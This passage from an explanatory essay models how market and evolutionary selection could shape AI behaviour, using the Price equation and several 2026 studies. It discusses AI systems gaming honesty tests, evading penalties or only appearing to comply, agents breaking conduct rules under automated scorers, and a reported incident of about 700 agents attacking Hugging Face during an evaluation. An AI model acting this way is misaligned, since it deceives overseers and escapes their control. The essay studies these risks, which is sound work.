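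Both cases are evidence about whether retraining and screening can offset a loss. Neither shows whether flattering or manipulative assistants grow faster than others, which would require comparing growth across many assistants with different scores. A company that drops a safety commitment under pressure from rivals, or delays a product over safety concerns, would likewise be a single case. It would show what one company did, and perhaps why, but calculating a covariance requires data on more than one company.

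#### Systems that improve themselves

Human retraining may matter less if AI systems increasingly design their own successors. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (2026) compares Darwinian evolution with Lamarckian evolution, in which successors inherit what their predecessors learned, and with evolution in which the system itself helps to generate and choose new variants. When learning works well enough, the Lamarckian kind adapts faster than the Darwinian, and the third kind adapts faster still. According to the paper, such systems may also reach whatever behaviour a mistaken evaluation rewards sooner, without correcting the mistake.

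Boudry and Friederich see less reason to worry about natural selection among AIs, because an AI that planned its own evolution would not be selecting blindly. Their view and the market-selection argument could both be right. Deliberate self-improvement would move much of the change into the Price equation's transmission term, and the direction of that change would then depend on the AI's goals and on how people evaluate the results.

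*Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) recommends evaluating individual updates and whole lineages as well as the current system, because a local failure can persist through later versions. Records of these evaluations would provide the changes between parent and successor that the Price equation's transmission term averages.

### What the trait measures

Hendrycks calls behaviour "selfish" when it helps an AI propagate its own information, often at the expense of others, even if the AI has no selfish intention. An AI that automates a task and leaves people jobless counts as selfish, and so does one that becomes so charming that its users would object to losing it.

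If selfishness is defined so broadly that it is close to fitness, a positive covariance between selfishness and growth is almost guaranteed. But the conclusion is then only that AIs that are good at spreading will spread, and some of them may do so because they are honest and useful. Boudry and Friederich make a similar point about cocker spaniels, whose genes one could describe as cunningly using floppy ears to manipulate people. If selfishness instead means deceiving people or resisting their control, the conclusion is alarming, but someone has to show that such behaviour helps an AI grow. The argument sounds strongest when it uses the broad meaning for the evidence and the narrow one for the conclusion.

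A narrower trait such as honesty avoids this problem but is hard to measure. Hendrycks notes that people who train AIs to tell the truth reward them for saying what people *think* is true. A higher honesty score might therefore mean that a model has become more honest, or that it has learned what the testers want to hear.

Suppose retraining raised every score in the original market by 0.05, but only 0.01 of that gain was real honesty and the other 0.04 was better test performance. If the scores were accurate before retraining, average real honesty would have fallen by 0.027 even though the average score rose. The Price equation would hold exactly for both quantities, so it could not be used to tell which one the analyst had entered.

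In the scenario Kulveit and colleagues describe, people can lose influence even if every AI does what it is told. The relevant trait therefore belongs to companies and institutions, and scoring individual AI systems would not settle the argument. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking, among other things, the fraction of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI systems and how much money AI systems spend without supervision. With those figures for enough companies, a researcher could check whether the more automated ones gain market share, and how much of the overall change in automation comes from companies automating themselves.

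## Models that forecast how selection changes AI behaviour

Even with complete figures of that kind, a forecast would need a fitness model and a rule for what successors inherit. A small invented market illustrates such a forecast and how easily it changes when either the model or the rule changes.

### Growth against retraining

Suppose some AI agents are cautious, meaning they ask permission before taking risky steps, and others are incautious. Each period, use of incautious agents grows faster than use of cautious ones by a fraction s. Developers then retrain the agents, which makes a fraction m of the incautious agents' successors cautious. The closure is the assumption that s and m stay constant.

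Let x be the incautious share of use. If cautious agents have a fitness of 1, incautious ones have a fitness of 1 + s and mean fitness is 1 + sx. Growth raises the incautious share to x(1 + s)/(1 + sx), and retraining leaves a fraction 1 − m of that:

x′ = (1 − m)(1 + s)x/(1 + sx)

Unless x is zero, it stops changing only when 1 + sx equals (1 − m)(1 + s). Solving for x gives the share at which the market settles:

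x* = ((1 − m)(1 + s) − 1)/s

With s = 0.1 and m = 0.05, this is (0.95 × 1.1 − 1)/0.1, or 45 per cent. If m is at least s/(1 + s), which is 9.1 per cent here, incautious agents die out.

At 45 per cent the selection term is +0.024 and the transmission term is −0.024, so the average stays the same. An observer who saw only the average might conclude that selection had stopped, although incautious agents would still be outgrowing cautious ones by a tenth every period.

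The market can take a long time to settle. The table follows two markets with the same s and m but different starting shares.

| Periods from now | Incautious share, starting at 1% | Incautious share, starting at 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 2.3% | 56.8% |
| 50 | 7.7% | 47.6% |
| 100 | 29.2% | 45.3% |
| 200 | 44.7% | 45.0% |

If a period lasted six months, these markets would look completely different for decades, and their averages would move in opposite directions.

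The settled share is also very sensitive to m. With s = 0.1, each extra percentage point of retraining lowers it by 11 points, so a forecaster who estimated m as 5 per cent when it was 7 would predict a settled share of 45 per cent instead of 23.

The assumption that retraining works in only one direction matters even more. If m is 10 per cent, one-way retraining eliminates incautious agents. But if developers who envy their rivals' growth also make 1 per cent of cautious agents' successors incautious, the incautious share settles at 23 per cent.

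It is also doubtful that s is constant. If the advantage of incautious agents fell linearly from 10 per cent when they were very rare to zero when they made up the whole market, a retraining rate of 5 per cent would hold them at 27 per cent of the market instead of 45 per cent.

The size of s also depends on how well buyers can judge performance. The economist Balázs Szentes has modelled machines sold on noisy signals of their performance. Suppose that incautious agents in the invented market perform better, but noise hides half of their advantage from buyers. Then s is 0.05, the threshold for m falls to 4.8 per cent, and a retraining rate of 5 per cent eliminates the incautious agents. If cautious agents performed better, noise would do harm by weakening selection in their favour.

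### Users who copy one another

A modeller can let s emerge from how the agents interact instead of assuming its value. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) simulated 512 users, each with an AI assistant, in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. Each user chose one of three language models and told it to be "Collective" or "Selfish". The models had already written 512 strategies, as short computer programs, for each game and each pairing of model and instruction.

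The assistants play three games in which each player gains by taking more or contributing less, but everyone suffers if too many do so. In the public goods game, for example, each player keeps one unit or contributes it. The game doubles all contributions and divides them equally among the players. A contributor gets back half of their own unit in a group of four but only about 0.03 units of it in a group of 64.

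After four games, each user compares results with one other user chosen at random. The user copies the other's model and instruction with probability

1/(1 + e^(−d))

where d is the other user's payoff minus their own, on a scale from 0 to 1. The probability is 50 per cent for equal payoffs and at most 73 per cent, so users often copy someone who did worse. They then receive a new strategy from the set for that model and instruction. There is also a small chance of a random change to either choice. Willis and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds of copying 100 times for each game and group size.

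The table gives averages over the last 100 rounds of copying. Welfare is 0 per cent at the lowest total payoff the game allows and 100 per cent at the highest.

| Game | Collective users, groups of 4 | Welfare, groups of 4 | Collective users, groups of 64 | Welfare, groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public goods | 40% | 65% | 11% | 4% |
| Avoiding a shared disaster | 18% | 57% | 9% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 56% | 91% | 19% | 15% |

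Willis and colleagues think group selection probably kept Collective instructions common in two of the small-group games. By chance, some groups of four consist entirely of Collective users and do very well, while all-Collective groups of 64 almost never form. But small groups can't fully explain the result, because if Collective assistants always contributed to the public good and Selfish ones never did, a Selfish assistant in a group of four would still earn half a unit more per round, whatever the others did. So the result probably also depends on strategies that respond to how many others contributed earlier.

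Playing 16 games between comparisons instead of four made little difference. Making users more responsive to payoffs generally reduced the Collective share. But in small groups harvesting a shared resource, welfare rose as the Collective share fell, because users moved to a model whose Selfish strategies also did well in that game. A forecast about instructions therefore does not always predict outcomes such as welfare.

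The simulation also shows that the choice of population affects which term of the Price equation a change belongs in, but not the forecast. If the population consists of instructions, a user who switches to Selfish adds to the growth of that instruction, so the change belongs in the selection term. If the population consists of users, the same switch is a change within one member, so it belongs in the transmission term.

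Willis and colleagues call their analysis "structural rather than predictive". They want to know which mixtures the copying process moves towards, not when a real market would reach them. They assume that users have no brand loyalty or switching costs and that nobody retrains the models.

### Copies that share a risk

In both of these models, agents compete on average success. A different behaviour can grow fastest if one event affects every copy of an agent at once. *Alignment by Socialization* (Brennan, Lo and Zhao, 2026) models a lineage, meaning all the copies of one agent. In each generation, every copy must either complete its task or follow a rule of conduct that conflicts with the task. The environment then rewards one of these actions, the same one for all copies. Each copy that took the rewarded action leaves k successors, and the others leave none.

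Successors inherit a tendency instead of a fixed action: a share f of the lineage completes the task. If the environment rewards the task with probability p, the lineage's long-run growth rate is

log k + p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

Its derivative with respect to f is p/f − (1 − p)/(1 − f), which is zero only when f = p. The lineage grows fastest if it completes the task as often as the environment rewards doing so.

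Suppose the environment rewards the task 80 per cent of the time and k is 2. In the long run, a lineage with f = 0.8 grows by about 21 per cent per generation. With f = 0.95 it grows by 5 per cent, and with f = 0.5 it does not grow. If every copy always completes the task, the lineage doubles each generation until the environment first rewards conduct, which takes five generations on average, and then it dies out. Yet a single copy does best by always completing the task, because it then earns a reward 80 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent at f = 0.8.

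The Price equation for one generation does not show this. When the environment rewards the task, only copies that completed it leave successors, so the selection term for completing the task is +0.2. But their successors again complete it only 80 per cent of the time, so the transmission term is −0.2 and the average doesn't change. Selection becomes visible only when one compares lineages with different values of f over many generations.

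Whether conduct survives in this model depends on p. In a testing environment where an automated scorer checks only task completion, p = 1, so selection favours agents that always complete the task. The result also depends on how much risk the copies share. If the environment sets one rewarded action for all copies only half the time, and otherwise sets it separately for each copy, the best f rises from 0.8 to 0.88. If it always sets the action separately, the best f is 1.

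Brennan and colleagues also forecast what happens when an agent learns from people and then trains in such a testing environment. Their simplest learner counts how often each action has earned a reward. Suppose that it has met a situation N times among people who never rewarded the task there, and then n times in the testing environment. If it began with no preference, it now breaks the rule with probability

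(1 + n)/(2 + N + n)

After 100 lessons from people, it takes 100 contrary lessons to raise the chance that a decision is a violation to one half. But an evaluator who checks one decision after each contrary lesson will more likely than not have seen a violation after 12. After 1,000 lessons from people, it takes 1,000 contrary lessons to raise the chance to one half, and the evaluator will more likely than not have seen a violation after 37.

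Small neural networks matched this forecast only under some kinds of training. After 139 lessons from people and about 21 contrary ones per situation, the formula gives a violation rate of 14 per cent. A network that learned to predict which action would earn the reward, and kept reviewing all its past examples, had a rate of 12 per cent. Networks that learned to predict the reward but trained on only the latest example broke the rule more than 97 per cent of the time after three or four contrary lessons. Networks trained by reinforcement learning moved towards always taking the action that had earned rewards more often, instead of matching the frequencies. Developers often use reinforcement learning on language models, so those models may not match frequencies either.

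### Help after a failure

Lo and Zhao (2026), in *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, examine when shared risk would lead selection to favour AI that helps people, even if helping somewhat reduces its own spread. Copies of one system may run on the same infrastructure, so a single failure can stop most of them. If people then restore the copies that have helped them, a tendency to help works like insurance against such failures.

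A simplified version with invented numbers shows how this works. A self-directed copy uses all its resources to spread. In four periods out of five, it leaves 2 successors, while a helpful copy leaves 1.6. In the fifth, a shared failure occurs, after which people restore helpful copies at a rate of 0.9 per copy and self-directed ones recover at a rate r. The table shows the share of helpful behaviour that gives a lineage the fastest long-run growth.

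| Recovery of self-directed copies (r) | Best share of helpful behaviour |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 90% |
| 0.3 | 60% |
| 0.5 or more | 0% |

When r is 0.1, a self-directed copy still leaves more successors on average than a helpful one, 1.62 against 1.46. But selection favours lineages that are mostly helpful, because they lose much less in a failure.

Lo and Zhao find that helping can lose its advantage if the recovery rate r rises, either because people can't tell helpful systems from self-directed ones or because AI systems learn to restore themselves. A growing AI population can also leave too little human help for each system. And people may stop choosing carefully, since choosing takes effort and everyone shares the benefits. Even when selection favours some help, it may not favour enough for people to survive.

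Penalties for self-directed behaviour can fail because systems gain by ignoring penalties that are too weak, and may gain more by evading controls or only appearing to comply when penalties are too strong. Helpful behaviour established under strict controls erodes after the controls end, unless people continue to give helpful systems an advantage.

### Learning that successors inherit

*Adapting the Process of Adaptation* adds learning to the model of lineages with a shared risk. Suppose that action A's success rate rises from 40 to 60 per cent, so the best share of copies taking A also rises from 40 to 60 per cent. One copy in 10,000 belongs to a lineage that already has the new best behaviour, and the rest belong to a lineage that still has the old one.

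The average distance from the best behaviour is then

(1 − q)(0.6 − f)

where q is the share of the adapted lineage and f is how often the other lineage takes A. Selection reduces this distance by raising q, and learning reduces it by raising f.

With selection alone, the odds of belonging to the adapted lineage rise by about 8 per cent per generation. The paper measures progress by how much growth a population loses by behaving suboptimally. Near the best behaviour, this loss is roughly proportional to the square of the population's distance from that behaviour, so eliminating 99 per cent of the loss means reducing the distance to a tenth of its starting value. To do that, the adapted lineage must grow from one copy in 10,000 to nine in ten, which should take about 141 generations. Simulations took 145 on average.

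If the other lineage learns from experience and passes on what it has learned, closing a tenth of the remaining gap each generation, the wait falls to 22 generations. If it also tries a random improvement each generation before learning, the average wait is 6.2 generations.

Learning can also lead to the wrong behaviour. Suppose an evaluator rewards the learning lineage for taking A 55 per cent of the time, although 60 per cent is best. The lineage soon settles at 55 per cent. The adapted lineage eventually replaces it, but its advantage is only about 0.5 per cent per generation, so it would need around 1,800 generations to grow from one copy in 10,000 to half of the population.

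In this model, selection corrects a mistake in training, whereas according to the market-selection argument it would undo good training. The results differ because the model defines correct behaviour as whatever leaves the most successors. If customers preferred flattery, the same mathematics would predict that selection slowly removes honesty that developers had trained into their AI systems. The correction also requires a lineage with the better behaviour to exist from the start, because the model has no mutation to create one.

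### Selection between and within firms

Michael Harré's multilevel Price equation (2025) divides change in firms into between-group and within-group parts. Like any multilevel Price equation, it can only describe a change unless someone adds rules for growth and inheritance.

In the earlier two-firm market where use of dishonest assistants doubled and use of honest ones stayed the same, the covariance of growth and honesty was −0.0625 between firms and −0.1875 within them. Those figures don't determine the covariances in the next period. If the growth rule stays the same and nobody retrains the assistants, they will be −0.051 and −0.171. If the second firm instead copies the first firm's mix of assistants before the next period, the between-firm covariance will be zero. An analyst could use game theory to work out each firm's growth from its choices, but would still need a rule for how firms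 change those choices.

### Why the forecasts differ

The Price equation holds at every step of all the models, so their disagreement about whether undesirable behaviour spreads comes from their different assumptions. The table gives the assumption behind each forecast and an observation that would count against it.

| Model | Undesirable behaviour spreads if | Evidence against the forecast |
|---|---|---|
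| Invented market | The growth advantage outweighs retraining | Incautious agents persist although measured retraining is above the threshold and no cautious agents become incautious |
| Willis and colleagues | Selfish users earn more, and others copy them | Users in large groups copy high earners, but Collective instructions remain common |
| Brennan and colleagues | The environment seldom rewards good conduct | Lineages whose copies all act alike outgrow mixed ones even through shared setbacks |
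| Lo and Zhao | Self-directed systems recover without targeted human help | Systems that can restore themselves stay helpful without other incentives |
| *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* | Learning aims at the wrong target | Learning lineages move towards the best behaviour despite a faulty evaluator |

If the environment in Brennan and colleagues' model never rewarded conduct, selection would favour pure task completion, much as it favours Selfish users in large groups in Willis and colleagues' model. Willis and colleagues suggest that reputations or communication might support cooperation in such groups, and either would change the fitness rule.

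The invented market differs from Lo and Zhao's model mainly in holding human effort fixed. Its developers always retrain 5 per cent of incautious successors. In Lo and Zhao's model, selection also acts on the human effort. If the retraining rate, m, fell from 5 to 2 per cent because careful developers were losing money, incautious agents would settle at 78 per cent of the market instead of 45.

The evidence for these models comes mostly from mathematics and computer simulations. Willis and colleagues used strategies written by real language models but simulated the users. Brennan and colleagues tested small neural networks. They also propose an experiment in which people would first reward a language model for good conduct, and an automated scorer would then reward it only for completing tasks. They write that the connection to actual AI systems remains to be established. Their paper and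 Lo and Zhao's both mention a 2026 incident in which about 700 of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Brennan and colleagues acknowledge that such incidents don't show that selection produced the behaviour.

The invented market would be the easiest to check against a real one because it has only two parameters. Developers could estimate m by running the same test of caution on every version of their agents. Estimating s would require comparing the growth of cautious and incautious agents with similar prices and distribution. A forecaster could then use both estimates from one group of firms to predict the incautious share in another group before seeing its figures.
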